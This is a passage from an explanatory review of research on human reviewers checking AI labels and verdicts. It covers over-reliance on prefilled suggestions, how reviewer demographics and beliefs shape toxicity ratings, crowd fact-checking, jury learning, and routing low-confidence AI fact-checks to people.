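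### Why early errors and bonuses made no difference

Three wrong claims at the start didn't make people noticeably more suspicious of the next seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each claim separately. Another possibility is that many didn't notice the early errors. The researchers don't mention giving participants feedback, and without it, a wrong claim can reduce trust only in people who recognise it as wrong.

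The bonus may have failed because it was small, or because people doubted they would reach the top 10%. It also couldn't help participants find errors they lacked the knowledge to see. They caught 82% of the claims with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke the counting rules. A different payment scheme may do better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a scheme designed to counter over-reliance significantly reduced it among 180 participants.

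### Prefilled grades for horses' lung cells

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's claims, so they can't say how many of the wrong claims people would have caught unaided. Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues (2019) made that comparison in *Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods*, but with only 20 participants, ranging from people with no experience of cell samples to veterinary pathologists. The participants marked cells from horses' lungs in microscope images and graded each cell from 0 to 4 by its iron content, a sign of bleeding. Each participant labelled the same 20 images twice, once from scratch and once by correcting labels that an image classifier had already filled in. The gold labels were the majority verdict of three veterinary pathologists.

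| | From scratch | With prefilled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cells graded correctly | 67% | 74% |
| Time per image | 106 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Agreement between participants (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The prefilled labels cut working time by about 30% and raised accuracy, but the researchers had planted errors in some of them. In five images they removed the label from one cell, and participants restored 74% of the missing labels. In five others they raised all the grades by one step, and participants left 67% of the raised grades uncorrected.

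Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this. Participants gave the wrong grade about a third of the time when working from scratch, but when they were shown a wrong grade, they left it in place about two thirds of the time. Marzahl and colleagues don't report how well people graded those same cells from scratch, so the comparison is rough. They also mention that the software shaded each labelled cell in colour, which changed its appearance.

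Skill did not clearly protect participants from accepting wrong labels. Participants at every level accepted raised grades, and the two experts with the highest scores became about two percentage points less accurate with prefilled labels. Marzahl and colleagues therefore recommend prefilled labels for this task only if they are of high quality, and only for correcting which cells are labeled, not for finding wrong grades. Checking a classifier's labels is the same kind of work as finding wrong grades.

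The classifier alone graded 86% of cells correctly, but this may not mean that people made its labels worse. If the 74% includes the images with raised grades, participants started from labels considerably less accurate than the classifier's own.

The higher agreement between participants may not be a good sign either, because people who accept the same wrong label also agree with one another. A majority vote would probably have kept most of the raised grades too.

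### Noticing an error without acting on it

A reviewer may suspect that a label is wrong and still not change it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured suspicion and action separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed with the AI's score, and could revise their own. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted errors. The final analysis used 26 of these errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score.

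| | Planted errors | AI within one point of the reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI, out of 5 | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Experts clearly disagreed (1 or 2 out of 5) | 44% | 10% |
| Experts revised their own score | 21% | 17% |

The experts could often tell that something was wrong, but more than half the time they didn't clearly disagree with a planted error. They recognised larger errors more easily, disagreeing with 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

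Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their own rating, but this doesn't show that the experts failed to act. An expert who gives a video 4 points, then sees the AI give it 1 and disagrees, has good reason to stay at 4. Only about 11 of the 312 ratings moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, which is 17% of the revisions made after a planted error.

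Reviewers who keep their own score do no harm here, because the AI's score doesn't take effect. With the hate-speech filter, a label stays in force unless a reviewer rejects it, so a reviewer who doubts a wrong label but does nothing lets the error stand. The extra typing in Beck and colleagues' study may similarly have led people to notice errors without reporting them. Their design can't distinguish people who noticed an error and let it pass from people who looked less carefully because they didn't want to find one.

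### Anchoring, effort and trust

Reviewers may accept a wrong label for at least three reasons. One is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it, even if they try to judge independently. Reviewers may also want to save effort. Finally, they may trust the machine because it has usually been right or because they think well of AI in general.

Comparing people who see a machine's suggestions with people who don't can show that suggestions cause errors, but not why. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring, some of them with an AI's suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people without suggestions made significantly fewer errors. Tutors who saw only the AI's answer were wrong on 66% of these questions, and crowd workers on 76%. Anchoring on the answer, saving effort and trusting the AI could each produce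 this result.

Even a person's own earlier answer doesn't always reveal what they relied on. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance is visible only when that earlier answer differs from the machine's. If the two match, the person may have had the same wrong idea independently.

Beck and colleagues' typing requirement is the best evidence here that effort matters, because it changed the work but not the claims. Effort explains Marzahl and colleagues' result less convincingly. Marking a missing cell probably takes at least as much work as changing a grade, yet participants did it much more often. Anchoring could explain the difference, since a missing cell has no wrong grade to act as an anchor, but a missing cell may also be easier to notice than a grade one step too high.

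To isolate trust, researchers can show everyone the same wrong answer and change only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by attributing a deliberately wrong mark on a piece of student work to either an AI or a person. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the mark was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after teachers revised it was 22% larger if they thought an AI had given it, as The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports. When the mark was too lenient, the stated source made no significant difference.

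Both groups saw the same number, so anchoring to it could have affected them equally but can't by itself explain the 22%. Teachers may have trusted the AI more, or found it easier to overrule a colleague. Since the source mattered only for harsh marks, the result doesn't support a general claim that people trust AI more than they trust other people.

Evidence is mixed on whether people adjust their trust in a machine during a task. Beck and colleagues found that three early errors had no effect. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. Trust may change only when people can see how often the machine is right.

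### When suggestions raise accuracy and hide errors

One argument for suggestions is that people often do better with them on average. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points in Marzahl and colleagues' study. On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, Dong and colleagues' experts also moved closer to the reference scores, from an average distance of 0.87 points to 0.73. That improvement is less certain, because a researcher had consulted the AI's comments when setting the reference and the experts might have improved on a second look without the AI. Measured against the experts' own first scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

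Higher average accuracy is compatible with missing more of the machine's errors. The effect on accuracy is

change = (share of labels that are right × gain on those) − (share that are wrong × loss on those)

Suppose the filter labels 90% of pages correctly, and without seeing its labels, reviewers judge 75% of pages correctly, whether or not the filter is right. When they see the labels, they judge 90% of the correctly labelled pages correctly, but only 50% of the wrongly labelled ones. Their overall accuracy rises from 75% to 86%, but the share of the filter's errors they catch falls from 75% to 50%.

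Both claims therefore hold if the machine is right often enough for the gain on its right labels to outweigh the loss on its wrong ones, which with these numbers means more than 62.5% of the time. A firm that wants accurate labels should then show reviewers the suggestions. But if the firm hires reviewers to find the filter's errors, they would catch fewer of them when shown the suggestions, and the firm wouldn't see this from the higher average accuracy.

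A model's suggestions can also help reviewers when the model is right without measurably hurting them when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made people considerably more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong, which is where they most needed to correct it. The paper interprets this difference as a sign of over-reliance.

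### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

A firm can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's, so that they have to examine the item and no suggestion can anchor their first answer. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study worked this way, and planted errors rarely moved their scores in the wrong direction. But no other group saw the AI's scores first, so the study can't show how much of this resistance came from the order. The participants were experienced teachers and had received a warning, which may also have helped them resist the errors.

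People who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer may still change their minds afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied the order in two experiments where people judged defendants accused of crimes. Participants received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgement, and wrong support affected their decisions. A firm should therefore store both the first and final answers, so that it can see when people abandon a correct judgement.

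A review can also leave out the step in which reviewers decide whether to contradict the machine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, some people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, and their results did not show the same difference between questions the model got right and those it got wrong. Reviewers of the hate-speech filter could likewise label pages without seeing the filter's labels, and a program could pick out the pages where the labels differ. A reviewer then couldn't notice an error and fail to report it.

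Labelling from scratch is slower: at Marzahl and colleagues' speeds, a person labels about 34 images an hour from scratch and 49 with prefilled labels. Prefilled labels therefore help a reviewer find more errors per hour only if the share of errors caught is at least 70% of the share the reviewer would catch alone. In the invented example, the share falls from 75% to 50%, which is 67% of what it was, so labelling from scratch would find slightly more errors per hour.

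The larger problem is false alarms, because every mistake a reviewer makes on a correctly labelled page now looks like an error by the filter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and reviewers judge 75% of pages correctly. Reviewers will disagree with the filter on about 38 pages that it labelled wrongly and about 238 that it labelled correctly. A second reviewer then has to check those 276 pages, and if they see both answers and know which one is the filter's, their trust in the machine can still affect the verdict.

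## How the make-up of the reviewer pool changes which errors are reported

A reviewer's attitude to AI helps predict how many of a machine's errors they report. Political views, race and age may matter too, but researchers can test this only after deciding what counts as an error. Fact-checkers can investigate whether a news story's claim is true. But people may not agree on whether a comment is insulting, so two groups that report different errors may each be right by their own standard.

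### Collecting opinions or applying a policy

A firm can settle what counts as an error by writing a policy. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022 between prescriptive labelling, which asks people to apply a written rule and discourages them from using their own views, and descriptive labelling, which encourages those views. If the firm's policy says that abuse of a single person isn't hate speech, a reviewer who reports such abuse has raised a false alarm. If the firm has asked for opinions, the same report is useful information about how people see the page.

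The choice of whose labels to count also affects how accurate a classifier appears. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a classifier of toxic (rude, abusive or hateful) comments. By the majority's labels, the classifier ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one about 95% of the time. When the earlier researchers took account of people outside the majority, the figure fell to 73%. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, people disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic.

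### What beliefs predict about toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 crowd workers in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords but didn't insult any group. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, without being given a definition, and then answered questions about their beliefs.

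The raters' answers suggest how they would judge a classifier's labels, although they weren't checking a classifier. Someone who sees nothing racist in a prejudiced post would probably approve the label "harmless", and someone who finds swearing offensive might reject that label on a post that contains swearing but insults nobody.

The table shows how participants' traits correlated with their ratings. A dash means that the researchers found no significant association.

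| | Prejudiced posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

Conservative participants were more lenient about prejudiced posts but stricter about swearing. A firm with a mostly conservative reviewer pool should therefore expect more false acceptances of prejudiced posts and more false alarms about swearing. Telling reviewers to be stricter can't correct both.

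Participants' race predicted their ratings much less than their beliefs did. Black participants rated the prejudiced posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated posts in African American English. By a rough calculation, race accounts for 1 or 2% of the variation in how offensive people found the prejudiced posts, while the score for racist beliefs accounts for about 26%. A firm that recruits reviewers by race to get a range of views on racism may get less variety than it expects.

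The correlation with racist beliefs is partly a matter of definition, though. The questionnaire measured, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts contained the claim that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that claim is unlikely to call the post racist. Participants rated the posts before answering the questions about their beliefs, so the posts could have influenced their answers.

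The first study used only five posts of each kind, so its results might also depend on the particular posts. Sap and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black participants. Across this much wider range of posts, people with higher scores for racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less racist, and conservatives again rated African American English as more racist. The effect sizes are hard to compare with those in the first study, because the second used one question per attitude and analysed individual ratings instead of averages.

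Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial program that rates how toxic a text is. On prejudiced posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. They conclude that Perspective, like the first group, seems to underestimate the toxicity of such posts. The evidence is weak. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and a correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so Perspective could have given every prejudiced post a high score and still produced these figures. They call this part of the work a pilot study, and it tested the program as it was in 2021.

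### Problems that earlier audits had missed

People who notice different things may also look for errors in different places. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue that an audit run only by technical experts can cover only the hypotheses those experts think to test, while users see effects that experts never encounter. Their tool, IndieLabel, helps people without technical training form a hypothesis about where Perspective goes wrong, gather evidence for it and report it in a form that might convince developers.

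According to Stanford HAI, the AI institute at the researchers' university, the laypeople who tried the tool found the same problems with Perspective that experts had already documented, as well as biases that nobody had reported before. The rediscoveries show that the laypeople were reporting more than personal grievances. The new findings are harder to assess, because a bias that one group of users perceives may be a disagreement about what toxicity is. As with Beat the Machine, a search for problems also can't show how common they are.

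The benefit presumably depends on who searches. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with teachers in Hawaiʻi on designing auditing tools, notes that companies now rely on existing crowd-work platforms for user audits, and that this may not give the most productive results. A likely reason is that few workers on a general platform belong to the community that a particular error harms. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, announced a public prototype of the tool, which lets people who care about an issue volunteer for an audit. But volunteers choose themselves, so their reports can't show what a wider public would think.

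### Who calls a chatbot's reply unsafe

A firm could try to solve the problem by recruiting a large and varied pool. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, did this for conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

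Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar concerns. The researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any question. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five other experts verified the label.

The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. The sample seems to have been designed to include equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts labelled about half of them unsafe, the crowd's majority labelled roughly 60% of that half safe, even though a single yes among 16 answers was enough to make a rating "unsafe".

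Even with a varied pool, a majority vote passed many replies that experts rejected. Only a third of individual ratings were "unsafe", so a conversation needed an unusually high share of them for a majority to call it unsafe. The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong, though. The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels are a good standard for whether a reply breaks company policy, but Aroyo and colleagues treat the crowd's view as a second legitimate perspective on what is safe.

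They also found that agreement was higher within some groups of raters than within others, but the ranking depends on the measure. Latino and Latina raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and white raters did by two others.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) looks at how combinations of raters' traits relate to safety ratings of this kind. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race and ethnicity had no clear effect alone, but did in combination with gender or with how harmful the conversation was. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to say "unsafe", and East Asian women were less likely to. If a firm recruited "Asian women" as one group, these two tendencies could cancel out. However, models that included these combinations predicted ratings only about as well as models without them.

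### Why a group difference can say little about a person

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that demographic traits hardly help to predict how an individual will rate the toxicity of social media comments. They trained a neural network on 111,780 ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate final layer to predict each person's ratings. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

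The real groups did not significantly improve on either the original network or the random groups. For men's ratings, the average F1 score was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women's ratings, the three scores were between 62.2 and 62.4.

This is good evidence that knowing a person's group adds little once a firm has that person's own ratings. The network trained on an average of about 17 ratings per person. The evidence is weaker for new reviewers, whose ratings a firm doesn't have yet, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can help there. Their study also left out race and political views, and its comments covered toxicity in general. They expect groups to matter more when the comments are about the groups themselves, as in Sap and colleagues' study.

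Biester, Sharma and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels on four other tasks: judging the emotion in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of texts about age, and whether a writer believes a statement. They found almost no significant differences. Men chose moderate labels for sentiment more often, but neither men nor women agreed more with their own gender than with the other. The headline data came from only three men and three women. There are ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even the largest possible difference would arise by chance one time in ten. The other tasks had hundreds of participants, which makes those results more convincing, but none of the four tasks involved hateful or toxic language.

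The two lines of research are compatible, because a real difference between groups may not help predict individuals' judgments. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group would call a comment toxic. Someone who guesses "toxic" for everybody will be right 55% of the time. Knowing each person's group doesn't improve on this, because "toxic" is still the best guess for the first group, and either guess would be right half the time for the second.

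The same difference can matter a lot for a panel. If people decide independently, a panel of 15 from the first group will call the comment toxic by majority vote 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a panel of 15 from the second. So a firm can't reliably predict a reviewer's vote from their background, but it should expect the mix of backgrounds to affect some verdicts, especially on comments that divide people almost evenly.

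### Balanced crowds and professional fact-checkers

Reviewers' ratings can be checked against a firmer standard for news articles than for toxic comments. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used articles selected by a Facebook algorithm that favoured widely shared items, civic and health topics, and articles that looked likely to be misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them. In February 2020, 1,128 American crowd workers each rated 20 articles. Half saw only the headline and first sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's name. The workers took an average of 36 seconds per article.

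The researchers then simulated crowds in which half the people preferred the Democrats and half preferred the Republicans. They compared each crowd's average accuracy rating with the fact-checkers' average. When raters saw the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.58 for a crowd of eight and 0.66 for a crowd of 22. The average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small balanced crowd can match professionals, at a cost of about 90 cents per article for ten ratings.

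The comparison slightly favours the crowd. It compares the crowd's ratings with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, but compares the fact-checkers only in pairs, and an average contains less random error than one person's ratings. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, each fact-checker should correlate at about 0.69 with the average of the other two. By that standard, a crowd of 22 comes close to a single fact-checker but doesn't beat one, which is still impressive given that the crowd did no research.

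Crowd workers who preferred the Democrats agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did those who knew more about politics or did better on a test of reflective thinking. If fact-checkers have a liberal bias, as many Republicans believe, the political difference might only show that Democrats share the fact-checkers' views. But Republicans also agreed less with the fact-checkers on articles that weren't political, which a liberal bias can't easily explain.

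Yet a crowd of 26 drawn only from the better half on any of these traits did not do significantly better than the balanced crowd. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual mistakes, so selection could add little. Selection did reduce the number of people needed, since a selected crowd reached the fact-checkers' level of agreement with only about half as many. This resembles the earlier finding that a mixed pair of reviewers from two pools can do well if the pools make different mistakes.

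### How the choice of articles affects the result

The three professional fact-checkers all put an article in the same category ("true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure") only 49% of the time, and they agreed less about political articles than about others. The crowd did considerably better on the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous.

| | Fact-checkers unanimous (102 articles) | Fact-checkers divided (105 articles) |
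|---|---|---|
| Crowd rates a true article above one that isn't | 90–92% of the time | 74–78% of the time |
| Crowd correctly sorts articles into true and not true | 83% | 74% |

Two studies could therefore report accuracies nine points apart for the same crowd only because one used clear-cut articles and the other used contested ones. Allen and colleagues found a similar effect when they reanalysed an older set of headlines hand-picked by researchers. The crowd did substantially better on those headlines than on Facebook's articles.

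The age of an article may also matter. The fact-checkers finished in January 2020, almost three weeks before the crowd workers began, so no article was new when the crowd saw it. Some participants may already have heard how a story turned out. A platform would want ratings within hours, when neither crowds nor experts have much evidence. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that both groups might perform differently when the facts are changing quickly, as they did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

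Facebook's selection of articles is another source of uncertainty, because the researchers couldn't inspect the algorithm. They mention that the company may have supplied articles that were easy to classify. They also excluded 299 of the 796 articles they received because the headline and first sentence contained no factual claim. This would have removed misleading articles with vague headlines, which people who read only headlines could hardly have caught.

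### An error that only a minority reports

A balanced crowd works in American politics partly because the two parties are about the same size, so neither can outvote the other. Allen and colleagues warn that elsewhere, a majority could rate false claims about a smaller group as true. The invented example below shows how this can happen with the hate-speech filter.

The firm has 100 reviewers, ten of whom belong to a small religious community. The filter has labelled two pages "harmless". One contains a coded insult against the community. Nine of the ten members recognise the insult, but only nine of the other 90 reviewers do. The other page contains a crude joke that insults nobody, though some people dislike it.

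| Reviewers who reject the label "harmless" | Community members (10) | Everyone else (90) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page with the coded insult | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Page with the crude joke | 2 | 16 | 18 |

The same share of reviewers, 18%, objects to each page, so a majority vote approves both. If the firm instead acts whenever 15% object, it will catch the insult but also block the joke. Adding reviewers with the same mix of backgrounds would only make the firm more certain of the 18% figure.

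If the firm reports the results by group, the difference is obvious, because 90% of the community rejects the first label and only 20% rejects the second. But comparing groups takes many reviewers, since a panel of five people chosen at random from this pool would include no community member 59% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues collected enough ratings to compare groups, but at about two minutes per conversation, their 123 raters must have spent about 1,400 hours in total on 350 conversations.

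In a small group, most members can also object to a correct label by chance. Suppose that each reviewer rejects a correct label 20% of the time, and the firm takes a second look whenever most members of any group object. With ten groups of three people, it would take a second look at about 67% of its correct labels. With 15 people in each group, the figure falls to 4%, but each page needs 150 reviewers. It makes more sense to collect this many judgments on only a sample of pages, to learn which groups see errors that others overlook.

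A group's objection also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Community members in the example recognise an insult that others miss, but in Sap and colleagues' study, people who scored higher on racist beliefs or were more conservative were more inclined to find African American English racist. A table of results by group would show both patterns in the same way, so someone at the firm would still have to decide which objections to act on.

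### Choosing whose judgments count

Gordon and colleagues want firms to make that decision openly. In jury learning, the firm specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, with a set number of seats for each racial group. The jurors come from an existing dataset, and a model predicts how each of them would rate a new comment, using the text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to. The system draws many juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently.

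In the example, a random jury of 12 would include about one community member, and about two jurors would reject the label on the coded insult. If the community had six seats, about six jurors would reject it, and with eight seats, seven or eight would. The community therefore needs more than half the seats to overturn the label reliably. The joke gets two or three objections whatever the jury's make-up, so changing the make-up can separate the two pages, while lowering the threshold couldn't.

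Gordon and colleagues tested the method with 18 people who moderate online communities. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The method's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

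The 14% shows that the choice of jurors affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts are better, since there was no agreed answer to check them against. Some verdicts may also depend on very few people. In Orlikowski and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, only 23 of 5,002 people described themselves as non-binary. If the proportion is similar in the full dataset of 17,280, about 80 people represent all non-binary jurors, and most of those people rated only about 20 comments each.

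Predicted jurors are least reliable on content unlike anything the model has seen, which is where a firm most needs them. A community member might recognise a new coded insult at once, but a model that has never seen the code can't predict that. Gordon and colleagues note that taking the median protects against mistakes about a few jurors but is less effective when the model is wrong about most of them. The firm would then get a nearly unanimous predicted verdict of "harmless" from a jury of community members, although none of them had read the page.

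Choosing the jury by topic raises a similar difficulty. Gordon and colleagues describe a news site that gives women four additional jury seats when someone posts in its women's rights category. That works if the page has a category. A firm that filters the open web would have to detect which group a page concerns, and coded insults obscure this. Real reviewers from the community could find such pages if the firm asked them to search, and the model could then learn from their ratings.

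Averaging remains the cheapest of these methods. It suits questions like those in Allen and colleagues' study, where people err in different directions and experts can check a sample of the results. For a filter that has to recognise insults against small groups, the firm needs to break the results down by group at least occasionally, or it will miss differences between groups that the average doesn't show. A jury is useful once the firm knows who disagrees and is prepared to defend its choice of whom to follow.

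## Dividing fact-checks between human raters and an AI rater

The crowds in Allen and colleagues' study judged news articles without AI. AI systems can now check facts too, so a firm has to decide which claims to give to people and which to give to AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a simple rule of giving people only the claims on which the AI has low confidence.

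### Which sentences went to people

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority's answer became the gold label.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the researchers had trained on human fact-checks. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with output in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, which was never below 0.5 because there were only two possible verdicts.

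If the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, the majority verdict of a group of people replaced the AI's verdict. With 33 usable runs, roughly the average number, a sentence went to people if 20 runs agreed (0.61) but not if 21 did (0.64).

The 475 human raters came from Prolific and weren't selected for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average.

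| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone (p = 0.012). In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report that the majority was 84.7% accurate on all sentences, but the AI was more accurate than the majority by either figure.

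The result is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 after seeing which cutoffs worked best on these same sentences. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

### When routing by confidence helps

The effect of routing depends only on the sentences that people receive:

accuracy = AI's accuracy on everything + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

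People rated 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%), and the AI rated the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Dividing the work therefore raised accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. If a better AI rater had judged 75% of the same 280 sentences correctly, giving them to people would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

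The next table converts the reported accuracies into numbers of errors.

| | Confidence 0.62 or less | Confidence above 0.62 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 | 1,918 |
| Errors by the AI alone | 111 | 125 | 236 |
| Errors after routing | 80 | 125 | 205 |

More than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that no person checked. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%. About 92% of the AI's confident verdicts were right, but they outnumbered its doubtful ones by nearly six to one.

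### Which kinds of help misled people

Jain and colleagues then tried to make people more accurate on the doubtful sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of these groups. The researchers don't report the last figure in the bottom row, but it follows approximately from the others.

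| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's explanation and verdict did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they relied on it too much and did much worse than unaided people. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

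The evidence for the harm is strong (p < 0.001), but it applies to verdicts that came with supporting information. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people (p = 0.042). Neither a verdict alone nor an explanation without a verdict had a statistically significant effect, though at least one of these results was close to the threshold.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the only significant one among nine comparisons. If no kind of help worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a p-value this low about 19% of the time. Quotations also didn't do significantly better overall than the full output with explanation and verdict.

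In another version, people saw two outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. These neither misled nor helped them, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the long text. Raters shown the AI's explanation and verdict still relied on them too much, even when they could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy.

### How much of the gain came from practice

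Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Using these raters' majority vote on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for people without help.

But the two groups worked at different times, and many of the later raters had already practised on the task. In a final round, the researchers tested people with and without help at the same time. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people and practically the same, 90.5%, when people saw quotations. It fell to 88.9% when they saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence.

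Unaided individuals had meanwhile improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. Much of the apparent gain from quotations may therefore have come from practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a possible reason. They conclude that a firm has to keep adjusting the help it gives raters as they improve. A firm would also need to keep testing unaided raters, or it could mistake the effects of practice for the effects of its tool.

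### Checking a random sample of confident verdicts

People never see the 125 confident errors under routing, but a firm could also give them a random sample of confident verdicts. A sample of 100 from the 1,638 confident verdicts would contain about eight errors. Suppose five lay raters judge each sentence, and their majority recognises 60% of the AI's errors and agrees with 85% of its correct verdicts. They would find about five errors and wrongly reject about 14 correct verdicts.

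If the raters' answers replaced the AI's, the sample would have about nine more errors. The firm would therefore need a trained fact-checker to settle the 19 or so disagreements. The 500 lay ratings would take about 20 hours at the speed of the first-round raters, who spent about 61 hours on the 280 doubtful sentences. This work would correct about five of the firm's 125 confident errors.

A random sample is more useful for measuring how often the AI is confidently wrong. The firm should send this sample straight to trained fact-checkers, since lay raters would reject about 19% of the verdicts when only 8% were wrong. If the fact-checkers find eight errors in 100 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3.5% to 15%, or roughly 60 to 250 errors among all the confident verdicts. A sample of 400 with the same error rate would narrow that range to roughly 90 to 180 errors.

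The firm can use such a check to detect when an update makes the AI less accurate but no less confident, which routing alone would not reveal. The check is less informative when errors are rare, because finding none in a sample of 100 would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. One of the targeted searches described earlier would be better for finding these errors rather than counting them.

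### Setting thresholds when reviewers make mistakes

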